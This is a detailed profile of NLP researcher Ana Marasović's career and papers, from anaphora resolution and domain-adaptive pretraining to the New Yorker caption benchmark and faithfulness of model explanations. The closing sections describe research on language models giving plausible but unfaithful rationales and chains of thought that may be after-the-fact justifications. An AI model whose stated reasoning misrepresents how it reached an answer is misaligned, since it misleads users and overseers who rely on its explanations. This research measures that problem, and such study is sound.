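# Ana Marasović: career and research, from Heidelberg to the University of Utah

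## Mathematics in Zagreb and a doctorate in Heidelberg, 2010–2019

Ana Marasović is an assistant professor at the University of Utah's Kahlert School of Computing. She researches natural language processing (NLP), the building and study of computer systems that handle human language. She describes her main interests as the overlap between NLP and two other areas, explainable AI (methods for showing why a model gave its answer) and multimodality (models that combine text with images or sound).

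The dates of Marasović's career come from her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). She earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Zagreb in 2013 and a master's in applied mathematics there in 2015. She then did a doctorate in computational linguistics at Heidelberg University from 2015 to 2019. She was a Young Investigator at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle from March 2019 to June 2022, and joined the faculty at Utah in July 2022.

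### Training an NLP model before and after 2018

When Marasović arrived in Heidelberg, researchers usually trained a separate neural network for each task involving text. *NLP's generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it*, her 2018 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, lists the steps. Researchers decide what the labels should be and label the data by hand. They split the labeled data into a part for training and parts for checking, choose a way to represent the input, train the network to map input to output, and measure its performance on the test part. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to shrink the difference between its output and the human labels. The network had to learn nearly everything about its task from those labels, which are slow and expensive to make.

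In 2018 researchers began to train models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a large network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in unlabeled text, which makes it a language model. In the second, shorter stage, fine-tuning, researchers train the model further on labeled examples of one task. It needs far fewer of these examples because it has already learned much about the language. BERT, the Google model that did most to make this approach routine, appeared in October 2018, a few weeks before Marasović submitted her thesis. Her doctoral papers use the earlier approach.

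Researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Where an answer is a stretch of text, the usual measure is the F1 score. It combines precision P, the share of a system's predictions that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct answers that the system found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a text contains 16 phrases to find, and a system marks 10 phrases, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62, which papers usually print as 62. F1 is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't score well just by marking everything.

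### From Zagreb to Anette Frank's group

Marasović came to language research from mathematics. Her Zagreb thesis was on latent semantic analysis, which uses matrices to compare texts by their patterns of word use. According to her student *Curriculum Vitae*, she also worked as a lab assistant in the mathematics department and spent August 2014 at a Zagreb company, predicting which telecom customers would leave.

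In Heidelberg she joined the group of Anette Frank, a professor of computational linguistics there since 2007, who later also worked on measuring whether models' explanations faithfully reflect how the models work. Her post was part of AIPHES, a research training group on "Adaptive Preparation of Information from Heterogeneous Sources" that the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded from 2015 to 2019. According to the DFG's *GRK 1994*, the first goal of AIPHES was to summarize many documents of uneven quality and style at once, and each doctoral project had at least two advisors and an international co-advisor. In *11 Ph.D. Positions in Darmstadt and Heidelberg* (2014), Frank had asked for candidates with degrees in computer science, computational linguistics or a related field, but in the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Deep Learning With Sentiment Inference For Discourse-Oriented Opinion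 Analysis* (2018), Marasović thanks Frank for taking her on with "almost no experience in natural language processing".

Her first publications, in 2016, were on determining what modal verbs mean in a given sentence, such as whether "can" expresses ability or permission. Through this work she also gained practice in collecting training data automatically, which she continued to do regularly. In the summer of 2017 she interned at Amazon in Berlin, working on sentiment models that learn from several kinds of text and have to work on a new one.

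She submitted the thesis on 30 November 2018, defended it on 24 January 2019, and received the degree magna cum laude. Heidelberg University's *Supervision* page lists the examiners as Frank, Michael Strube, and, as external examiner, Bonnie Webber of the University of Edinburgh. The library's record dates the thesis's online publication to 2020, so it may be listed under that year.

### Opinions that a text leaves unsaid

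The thesis begins by criticizing opinion analysis methods for recognizing only the attitudes a text states outright. Its main example comes from news coverage of an election in Zimbabwe. An official announces that Mugabe has won re-election with 1,685,212 votes against 1,258,758 for Tsvangirai, leader of the Movement for Democratic Change (MDC). The MDC's response ends with "We therefore as MDC do not accept this result."

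A good system of the time could report that the MDC had a negative attitude to "this result". A human reader knows that the result is Mugabe's re-election and easily infers that the MDC is probably against Mugabe and for Tsvangirai, although the sentence mentions neither man. To infer this, a program has to find the stated attitude, its holder and its target, work out what "this result" and "we" refer to, and then extend the attitude to the people involved. Lingjia Deng and Janyce Wiebe had already written rules for this last step, for example that someone who dislikes an event probably dislikes whoever benefits from it. But their system depended on the earlier steps, and about 21% of its errors came from wrongly detected stated attitudes.

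Marasović built models for two of the steps: labeling holders and targets, and resolving phrases like "this result". Despite the title, she proposed no new model for the inference itself. It remained a plausible assumption that improving these steps would improve the inference, and she writes in her abstract that the two tasks "presumably" support it.

### What "this" refers to

An anaphor is an expression that refers back to something earlier in a text, its antecedent. Most research dealt with anaphors for people, places and organizations, where number and gender help identify the antecedent. Those clues don't help with abstract anaphors, such as "this" or "this trend", which refer to a fact or event expressed in a whole clause. People also struggle to identify these antecedents. Annotators of ARRAU, a collection of texts with hand-marked anaphors, reached an agreement of only about 0.55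 on the exact antecedent, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

*A Mention-Ranking Model for Abstract Anaphora Resolution* (2017), by Marasović, Born, Juri Opitz and Frank, treated the problem as ranking. An older design made a separate yes-or-no decision about each candidate antecedent, so it never compared the candidates with each other, as *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) points out. A mention-ranking model scores every candidate and picks the highest-scoring one.

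The candidates are all the phrases and clauses that a parser, a program for grammatical analysis, finds in the sentence containing the antecedent. An LSTM, a type of network that processes words in sequence and carries information along, turns the candidate c into a vector, a list of numbers. The same LSTM does this for the sentence s that contains the anaphor. Further layers combine the two vectors, using their absolute difference and their element-by-element product, into a joint vector h. The score is then

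score(c, s) = W·h + b

where W and b are learned weights. During training, each example contributes a penalty of max(0, 1 + best wrong score − best right score). The penalty disappears only once the right candidate leads every wrong one by at least 1.

Hardly any labeled data existed, so Marasović and her co-authors generated their own. Their program searched parsed *Wall Street Journal* articles for verbs with an embedded clause and replaced each clause with an anaphor.

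In an invented example, the program starts with the sentence "The mayor doubts that the bridge will open in May, but the builders are confident." It replaces the clause after "doubts" with "this", which gives the anaphoric sentence "The mayor doubts this, but the builders are confident." The antecedent is the removed clause, "the bridge will open in May", so nobody has to label it. If a half-trained model scores the full clause 2.1, "will open in May" 1.4 and "the bridge" 0.3, the ranking is already right, but the full clause leads by only 0.7, less than the required margin of 1. The penalty is therefore 1 + 1.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, and training continues to push the scores apart.

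Clauses after conjunctions are handled similarly, with "because" plus a clause becoming "because of this" or "therefore". The method produced 8,527 training examples. Some read oddly, such as the thesis's example "The main feature of the new organization is this", where a person would have put "this" first.

The first test used six "shell nouns", abstract nouns like "fact" or "decision" that get their specific meaning from a clause elsewhere in the text. For this test the model was trained on about 114,000 examples that Kolhatkar and colleagues had built, and compared with their 2013 system. On five of the nouns, the new model's first choice was right in 76% to 93% of cases, against 35% to 70% for the older system. On the sixth, "reason", the new model was slightly worse (71.3% against 72%) until tuning raised its score to 87.8%.

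The second test mattered for the thesis because it tried models trained on the manufactured data on 600 abstract anaphors of all kinds from ARRAU. The best variant got 43.8% right with its first choice, compared with 27.7% for always picking the previous sentence. On noun phrases such as "this trend" it reached 51.9%. On bare pronouns no variant got above 29.1%, while a baseline that picked at random among clauses and verb phrases scored 35.2%. The pronoun result is awkward because every anaphor in the manufactured data was a pronoun or built around one. Marasović and colleagues also kept the best test score from ten trial settings, so the ARRAU scores are somewhat inflated.

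When the model received each candidate's grammatical category as input, it learned to favor full clauses and then stopped learning to distinguish between clauses. Removing the categories improved its top-ranked choices on ARRAU.

The paper had made the task easier by drawing candidates only from the sentence known to contain the antecedent. In her thesis, Marasović had the models search several preceding sentences as well. They still beat the baselines on every test set except one, a set of events. Combining manufactured and hand-labeled data gave mixed results, and she left finding a reliable way to combine them as an open problem.

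### Borrowing labels from a neighboring task

The other half of the thesis, on opinion role labeling, had an equally severe shortage of training data but a different remedy. Opinion role labeling finds the holder and target of an opinion expression. In "it feared violence", the holder is "it" and the target is "violence". The standard benchmark, a corpus of mostly news texts called MPQA, provided only about 3,100 opinions for training in each round. Semantic role labeling, which identifies who did what to whom, had 90,750 training examples. Its answers often match those of opinion role labeling, since the one who fears is usually the holder and the thing feared is usually the target. But in "I am very pleased that the Council has approved the protocol", the two roles are reversed.

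Marasović and Frank (2017), in *SRL4ORL*, a paper they presented at the NAACL conference in 2018, asked whether the larger task could help the smaller one anyway. They used multi-task learning, in which a single network trains on both tasks and shares parameters between them. Their baseline was a network that trained on opinions alone. They compared it with four ways of sharing:

- The fully shared model has everything in common except the output layer.
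- The hierarchical model predicts semantic roles from a lower layer and keeps the layers above for opinions.
- The shared-private model gives each task an extra stack of layers of its own.
- The adversarial version of that model adds a classifier that guesses which task a batch of data came from, and trains the shared layers to make it guess badly.

The scores below are F1 on the test data, averaged over eight runs. "Overlap" gives credit for any overlap with the correct phrase, while "proportional" gives credit according to how much of it overlaps.

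| Model | Holder, overlap | Holder, proportional | Target, overlap | Target, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | 80.4 | 77.5 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| Fully shared | 83.7 | 81.6 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Hierarchical | 82.8 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| Shared-private | 82.5 | 80.0 | 74.6 | 68.7 |
| Adversarial | 81.8 | 79.3 | 74.9 | 69.9 |

The fully shared and hierarchical models improved significantly on every measure. The gains were larger on the proportional scores than on the overlap scores, which suggests that the extra data helped the network find the boundaries of phrases. The fully shared model improved most by missing far fewer holders and targets. In at least half of the cases that it got right and the baseline got wrong, the baseline had marked nothing. For comparison, human annotators agree on targets at about 86 on the overlap measure. Somewhat surprisingly, the simplest design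 did as well as or better than those with separate layers for the cases where the two tasks diverge. However, Marasović and Frank did not tune the models' settings, and they warned that a firm comparison among the four would require it.

The scores also come from text in which someone had already marked the opinion expressions. Earlier systems had to find those expressions first and scored only about 55 F1 on linking targets to opinions, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

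Much of the paper is error analysis. Holders that both the baseline and the fully shared model found easily were on average 1.5 words from the opinion expression, while those that both missed were on average 7.6 words away. Some apparent errors were faults of the benchmark, such as when the models named a sensible holder but the annotators had marked none.

### The essay on generalization

In August 2018, with her thesis nearly done, Marasović wrote her essay for The Gradient, disputing news reports that machines matched people at reading comprehension and translation. She called the best models of the day "both brittle and spurious" because they failed when someone reworded a text without changing its meaning, and because they exploited accidental patterns in the data. One of her examples was a benchmark for judging whether a second statement follows from a first. A simple classifier got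 more than half of the answers right without seeing the first statement.

The essay reports on a NAACL workshop and groups its ideas under three headings. The first is building better assumptions about language into models. The second, which Marasović took from Yejin Choi, later her co-author, is giving models common sense. The third, from Dan Roth and Percy Liang, is testing models on kinds of data and tasks they were not trained on. She mostly relays other people's proposals, but she also asks reviewers not to penalize researchers who try the harder tests and get modest scores. *Highlights of NAACL-HLT 2018*, a report on the same conference, also describes a field turning from benchmark scores toward generalization.

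Some of the essay's criticism applied to her own methods. It quotes Christopher Manning, who found it strange that researchers who could not build linguistic assumptions into a network made "pseudo-training data" to introduce them. Her manufactured anaphors were much like this data. The essay also predates BERT, so its judgment that NLP was "nowhere near" human skill at language understanding applies to the models of mid-2018.

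That October she gave an invited talk on abstract anaphora at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, where she started work the following March.

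## The Allen Institute for AI and "Don't Stop Pretraining", 2019–2022

Marasović was a Young Investigator at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute, from March 2019 to June 2022. During that time, she also held a courtesy appointment at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering. Her first AI2 paper, on a 2019 dataset called Quoref, was closely related to her thesis. Quoref's questions require a reader to work out which expressions in a passage refer to the same thing.

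According to her curriculum vitae, Marasović's most frequent co-author in this period was Noah Smith, who had posts at both AI2 and the university. They wrote five papers together. She also wrote four with Matt Gardner, three with Matthew Peters, and two each with Iz Beltagy, Doug Downey and Yejin Choi.

Many of her other co-authors were students she mentored, usually together with one of these colleagues. Sarah Wiegreffe, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, interned at AI2 in 2020 and won its Intern of the Year award. Alexis Ross spent two years there as a predoctoral researcher before starting a PhD at MIT. Abhilasha Ravichander of Carnegie Mellon interned from June 2021 to June 2022 and was first author of CondaQA, a dataset about negation. On the web page of her current group, ANANAS, Marasović encourages prospective students to ask these former mentees what it was like to work with her.

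In 2021 and 2022, she also hosted *NLP Highlights*, an Allen Institute for AI podcast in which researchers talk about their work. The podcast is now on hiatus. Its latest episode, from February 2024, features Suchin Gururangan, first author of "Don't Stop Pretraining".

### The question and the model

In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and five colleagues asked whether a language model with very broad training still benefits from extra training on one kind of text. Marasović is the second author, after Gururangan and before Swabha Swayamdipta, Kyle Lo, Beltagy, Downey and Smith. The paper received an honorable mention for best paper at ACL 2020, one of the field's main conferences.

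Their model was RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 successor to BERT. It had learned to predict missing words in more than 160 GB of English books, encyclopedia articles, news, stories and web pages. With such varied training text, one model might have been enough for every purpose. Earlier studies had found that continued pretraining on specialized text helped, but each covered a single domain and started from a model trained on less varied text.

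Gururangan and colleagues chose four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. They estimated how much each domain differed from RoBERTa's original training text by comparing the 10,000 most frequent words in samples of both. News and reviews overlapped heavily with the original text, while the two scientific domains overlapped much less. The researchers expected extra pretraining to help most where the overlap was smallest.

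### DAPT and TAPT on one task

In each domain they picked two classification tasks. One of them, ACL-ARC, is to decide why a research paper cites another paper, for instance to give background or because it uses the other paper's method. There are six possible purposes and only 1,688 labeled examples for training. The F1 score is an average over the six categories, so a rare purpose counts as much as a common one. The team prepared RoBERTa for this task in five ways:

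- With fine-tuning only, they added a small output layer to RoBERTa and trained the whole model on the labeled citations. F1 was 63.0.
- For task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT), they first took the text of those same training examples without the labels, and had RoBERTa fill in blanks in it for 100 passes, with different words hidden each time. After the usual fine-tuning, F1 was 67.4.
- For domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), RoBERTa instead filled in blanks in 2.2 million computer science papers, for 12,500 training steps or about one pass through the collection. After fine-tuning, F1 was 75.4.
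- With DAPT first, then TAPT, then fine-tuning, F1 was 75.6.
- As a control, they applied DAPT with news articles, an irrelevant domain for this task. F1 was 66.4.

The control tested whether any additional text would have produced the same improvement. Most of the improvement disappeared when the text came from an unrelated domain.

The results for all eight tasks, as average F1 over five runs, were:

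| Task | Domain | Fine-tuning only | TAPT | DAPT | DAPT, then TAPT | Irrelevant domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (how chemicals and proteins interact) | Biomedicine | 81.9 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RCT (role of each sentence in an abstract) | Biomedicine | 87.2 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| ACL-ARC (purpose of a citation) | Computer science | 63.0 | 67.4 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
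| SciERC (relations between scientific terms) | Computer science | 77.3 | 79.3 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| HyperPartisan (whether news is partisan) | News | 86.6 | 90.4 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| AGNews (topic of a news item) | News | 93.9 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness (whether a review is helpful) | Reviews | 65.1 | 68.5 | 66.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| IMDB (whether a film review is positive) | Reviews | 95.0 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

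AGNews is at the other extreme from ACL-ARC. RoBERTa already modeled news text well, the task had 115,000 labeled examples, and fine-tuning alone reached 93.9. DAPT added nothing and TAPT added 0.6. TAPT outperformed DAPT on five of the eight tasks despite using far less text. Pretraining on an irrelevant domain gave worse results than fine-tuning alone on five tasks and better results only on the two in computer science.

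The ACL-ARC result is the paper's most striking but also one of its least certain. The test set has just 139 citations, and the baseline's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. An appendix gives scores on a separate set of 114 citations that the team used during development. On that set, the baseline scored 71.3 and DAPT 73.2, a gain of about 2 points instead of 12. Training on news articles, which had appeared to help on the test set, lowered the score to 68.1. The benefit of DAPT on scientific text is well supported, since all four scientific tasks improved on both their test and development sets, but 12 points is probably an overestimate for ACL-ARC.

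### Cost and transfer

Gururangan and colleagues compared the computational requirements of DAPT and TAPT on a version of RCT with only 500 labeled examples. DAPT used 47 GB of text and 12,500 training steps, and raised F1 from 79.3 to 82.5. TAPT used 80 KB and about 200 steps, which made it nearly 60 times faster, but it raised F1 only to 79.8, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. DAPT's extra computation is easier to justify for a group with several tasks in one domain, because the adapted model can serve as the starting point for all of them.

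They also tried options in between. In one, a lightweight program represented each sentence as a vector and picked out the sentences in the domain's text most similar to the task's examples. RoBERTa then trained on this selection together with the task's own text. With 500 similar sentences per example, F1 on the small RCT task rose to 81.7, and on ACL-ARC it matched full DAPT (75.5 against 75.4). Text people had already collected for the task but not labeled gave the best results for its size. On RCT, 27 MB of it gave 83.4, better than DAPT with 47 GB. The researchers therefore recommended that dataset builders also release their leftover unlabeled text.

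A model that has gone through TAPT for one task is a poor starting point for another, even in the same domain. When the team adapted RoBERTa to the text of RCT and then fine-tuned it on ChemProt, F1 was 80.4. Adapting to ChemProt's own text gave 82.6, and skipping the extra pretraining gave 81.9. Compared with adapting to the task's own text, the loss was 3.3 points on ACL-ARC but only 0.6 on RCT and 0.2 on SciERC. Two tasks can both use biomedical abstracts but differ in which abstracts they use and what language matters.

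### What later research kept and revised

These experiments used a model that is small by current standards, and each adapted copy performed one classification task. Today's large models write free text and handle many tasks, often without fine-tuning by the user. DAPT still became common practice for them, especially in medicine, where developers often released a medical version of a better general model after it came out.

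Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether those medical versions were better. They compared ten of them with the general models they were adapted from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. After fine-tuning, the medical models gained an average of 1.6 percentage points on questions of medical knowledge and showed no significant improvement on clinical notes.

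This seriously weakens the case for DAPT as a default, though it fits the 2020 results better than it may seem. The general models' training data may already have included much of the medical text, just as RoBERTa's had included plenty of news before the AGNews experiments. Several of the medical models also got their extra training from journal articles, which differ greatly from doctors' notes.

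Forgetting has also become a bigger problem. An appendix to *Don't Stop Pretraining* shows early signs of it, with RoBERTa's prediction error on general text rising from 1.19 to 1.63 after DAPT on biomedical papers. This hardly mattered for a model used only to label abstracts, but it matters for a chatbot that has been further trained to follow instructions. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) describe in *IKnow* how ordinary continued pretraining weakens that ability.

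One remedy, proposed in *ADEPT* (2025), is to duplicate the layers that matter least for general ability and concentrate the new training there. This beat continued pretraining of the whole network by up to 5.76% on general tests and 5.58% on mathematics and medicine, while training only 15% of the parameters. Another common remedy is to mix some of the original general text into the new material, but *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* (2025) describes this as only a partial fix.

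Mixing can also improve results in the target domain itself. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) trained small models from scratch and compared two ways of introducing specialized text before fine-tuning. They either switched completely to code or mathematics, as in DAPT, or blended the specialized text with general web text, using 20% code in one case. After fine-tuning, the blend led to better results in the specialized domain and less forgetting. However, it also began much earlier in training than the complete switch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

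The DatologyAI Team (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, put the specialized text into pretraining from the start. They used collections of music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs, each about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They repeated each collection throughout the pretraining of a model with one billion parameters, then trained the model on that collection alone. Compared with saving all the specialized text for the end, this lowered the final prediction error by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. On proofs, the model even beat one three times its size that had seen no such text during pretraining. The repetition is similar to TAPT's but happens much earlier in training. Only organizations that pretrain their own models can use this method, while DAPT works on any model whose parameters are available.

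Later studies support the 2020 paper's point that further pretraining helps more in domains more distant from the original training data. In the DatologyAI experiments, the smallest gain was in chemistry, the domain closest to web text. Liu and colleagues found large benefits for code and mathematics and almost none for material close to ordinary web pages. They could predict the benefit from the similarity of two collections' word counts, a measure close to Gururangan and colleagues' vocabulary comparison.

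Researchers still use DAPT where general models are weaker. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight chat models to German medicine, then blended each one's parameters with those of the original to preserve its ability to follow instructions. A judge model's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on medical exam questions. With only six models in the direct comparison, this difference in speed fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The early gains were mostly in clarity and style, so a partly adapted model can sound medically competent before it has acquired the knowledge. Only two of the eight models ended above their starting score on a test designed by physicians.

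DAPT can also help as one of several training stages. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained a model on writing about cartoon captions before teaching it to choose the funnier of two. The extra pretraining alone lowered its accuracy from 55.1% to 51.7%. But after two further stages of training, the model reached 64.4% with the extra pretraining and 58.2% without it. The test they used also came out of Marasović's time at AI2.

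### The New Yorker caption benchmark

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Editors choose three finalists and readers vote for the winner. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) turned 14 years of these contests into a benchmark of 704 cartoons. Jack Hessel of AI2 led the work, and the eight authors include Choi, Lillian Lee of Cornell and the cartoonist Robert Mankoff. Marasović did her part at AI2 but had moved to Utah by the time the paper won a Best Paper Award at ACL 2023.

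In one of the cartoons the coffee mugs are absurdly large, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" The benchmark has three tasks:

- In matching, the model picks the caption that belongs to a cartoon from five choices. The other four were finalists in other contests, so they are good jokes about the wrong picture.
- In quality ranking, it chooses between a finalist and a weaker entry for the same cartoon, such as "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous."
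- In explanation, it writes a few sentences on why the caption is funny.

Some models worked from the image. Others, which could not process images, received human-written descriptions of the scene and of what was odd about it. The accuracy scores below are percentages, given separately for finalists the public rated highly and those the editors chose.

| | Matching | Ranking, public's favorites | Ranking, editors' choices |
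|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Model that saw only the captions | 19.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| CLIP, from images | 62.3 | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4, from descriptions | 84.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| People, from images | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

On matching, people scored about 32 points higher than CLIP, the best model that worked from images. Even GPT-4, which was given a description of the scene, scored almost 10 points lower than people. The column on predicting the editors' choices is much weaker evidence about humor. A model that never saw the cartoon predicted those choices as well as people did, so the wording of the captions must help predict which one the editors chose. Marasović had criticized shortcuts of this kind in her 2018 essay.

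For the explanation task, crowdworkers compared GPT-4's explanations with ones that an author of the paper had written, and preferred the human version in 68% of cases. GPT-4 typically failed by misreading the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 mistook the hole for the modern architecture.

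Models have since narrowed the gap. Vural and colleagues report 83.3% on matching for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that worked directly from the images. Their own largest model reached 76.1% on ranking. These scores are higher than the averages for 21 non-experts, who got 53.0% on matching and 65.6% on ranking, but lower than those of a professional captionist, who got every item right on both tasks. The 94% in the original paper came from two of the paper's authors and a third person familiar with the project, so it is a better guide to what attentive enthusiasts can do than to what the general public can.

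Not every newer model does well. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose captions for 49 contests, and it agreed with the human preference in 51.0% of them. Agreement rose to 59.2% when the model answered as a range of invented people with detailed life stories, though both figures are rough because there were so few contests.

Other researchers have made the tasks harder or changed the grading. GPT-4 Turbo could already pick the better of two captions about 70% of the time, so *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) has models find one top-ten caption among others that the public had ranked around 1,000th. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) uses a grading model to check whether an explanation covers a specific element of the joke. This avoids relying on crowdworkers' preferences, which writing style can affect.

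## Testing whether a model's explanations match its reasoning

Since her time at AI2, Marasović has worked on whether an explanation shows how a model reached its answer. The crowdworkers who compared explanations of cartoon captions judged a separate question, which was how well each explanation accounted for the joke.

A free-text rationale explains an answer in ordinary sentences. For example, CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions with human explanations, includes the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". An annotator explained the correct answer, "have fun", by writing "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Models can write rationales too. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers call the text a chain of thought.

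Suppose a model gives the same rationale for the same answer. The rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. If the model chose "have fun" only because no other option starts with a verb, the rationale is plausible but unfaithful.

### Linking answers to rationales

One way to get faithful explanations was to use a pipeline of two models. The first reads the question and writes a rationale, and the second picks an answer using only the rationale and the options, so the answer has to come from the rationale. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2021), Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith found that this design works badly for questions that need common sense.

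They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, to choose answers with the help of human-written rationales. On v1.11 of CoS-E, which has five options per question, T5 got 68.6% right from the rationale alone and 80.8% when it also saw the question. The hamburger rationale shows why the question helped, since its writer meant it to be read with the question. The gap was about one point on E-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, whose annotators had instructions to write self-contained explanations.

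Machine-written rationales were even less useful. Accuracy from the rationale alone fell to 45.5% when the pipeline's first model wrote it, and to 53.2% when a single model produced both the answer and the rationale. The pipeline's first model writes its rationale before any model has chosen an answer.

The single model has a different weakness, because it could learn to answer and to explain as two unrelated skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore devised two tests of whether its answers and rationales are linked:

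- Robustness equivalence adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If answers and rationales come from shared processing, they should break down at about the same noise level. On v1.0 of CoS-E, both were stable up to a noise variance of 15 and both had failed by 20.
- Feature importance agreement finds the input words that matter most for the answer, hides the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and retrains the model. If the same words matter for the rationale, its quality should fall further than when random words are hidden. The researchers also ran the test in the other direction, from rationale to answer.

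T5 passed both tests on all the datasets. A model that failed would probably be explaining its answers independently of how it reached them, so passing is necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient. A model could pass with an unfaithful rationale if it used the words "trying to do" to find the only option with a verb, then used the same words to write about having a good time. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, also objected that the tests' thresholds for "similar" were loose and that Wiegreffe and colleagues had not justified several design choices.

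*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in relation to a "contract", something specific that a user expects of a model. Trust is warranted if it results from the model being trustworthy in that respect. A plausible but unfaithful rationale can therefore create unwarranted trust even when the answer is right.

Marasović discussed these ideas in October 2025 on the podcast Women in AI Research (WiAIR). The episode's description in the podcast's *All Episodes* lists among its topics intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how a model reasons, and extrinsic trust, which comes from seeing how well it performs. WiAIR posted that she would like AI regulation to resemble aviation's, with safety principles as the default.

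### A faithfulness score that tracked accuracy

By the time Marasović moved to Utah, chains of thought had become a standard way to improve models' answers. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues measured their faithfulness in a family of Anthropic models. For the comparison between model sizes they used a simple score:

U = share of questions that a model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought

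They argued that if a model gives the same answer with or without its stated reasoning, it didn't need that reasoning, which may be a justification after the fact. Reasoning with a high U therefore counts as unfaithful. U was lowest for a model with 13 billion parameters and rose for larger ones, which suggested that anyone who needs faithful explanations might have to avoid the most capable models.

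Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on the same eight multiple-choice benchmarks with three families of open models (Llama 2, Pythia DPO, and FLAN-T5 with the larger FLAN-UL2). In the Pythia models, the score also fell and then rose as model size increased, but it began rising at one billion parameters. In Llama 2, it was already rising from the smallest model, which has seven billion parameters.

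The smallest models couldn't do the tasks and tended to pick a favorite letter. A model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so U marks it as completely unfaithful. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and asked again without a chain of thought:

N = share of questions for which the model picks the same letter after the shuffle

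corrected score = U / N

For the model that always answers "A", U and N are both 1, so the corrected score is also 1. A hypothetical capable model might have a U of 0.8. When the options are reordered, it follows the right answer to its new position, so with four options it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time, which makes N about 0.25. Its corrected score is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2, so after the correction it looks less faithful than the weak model.

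After the correction, the score closely followed accuracy. R², the share of variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another, rose from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues advised against using changes in the answer to measure faithfulness. They rejected the literal reading of the corrected score, that models explain themselves unfaithfully whenever they are good at a task. A capable model may know an answer without writing out the steps, and the written steps could still match what it does internally.

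The correction probably produces part of the correlation, because models that answer correctly have a small N, and dividing by it gives a large score. The 0.74 correlation is therefore better evidence against the corrected score than against Lanham's original, though the favorite-letter problem affects the original too.

Answer accuracy has continued to complicate such tests. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested how well several automatic signals could detect chains of thought that human annotators had labeled unfaithful. Checking whether the answer was wrong worked at least as well as any purpose-built metric. It scored 0.696 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only a language model acting as judge did better, at 0.782. This links unfaithfulness to wrong answers, whereas Bentham and colleagues' results link it to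 right ones. The annotators couldn't see inside the models, so they may partly have been labeling bad reasoning as unfaithful.

Bentham and colleagues ended by proposing a different kind of experiment. Researchers could find the parameters that store the information in a reasoning step, alter them, and check whether this harms the answer more than altering random parameters does.

### Removing a reasoning step from the model

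Anette Frank, Marasović's former supervisor, had reached a related conclusion with Letitia Parcalabescu. They argued that existing tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, because the tests change the input text and compare the outputs. When they ran several of these tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely. They also introduced a measure that compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, much like the 2021 test of feature importance. They described this as a measure of self-consistency too, though one closer to the model's internals.

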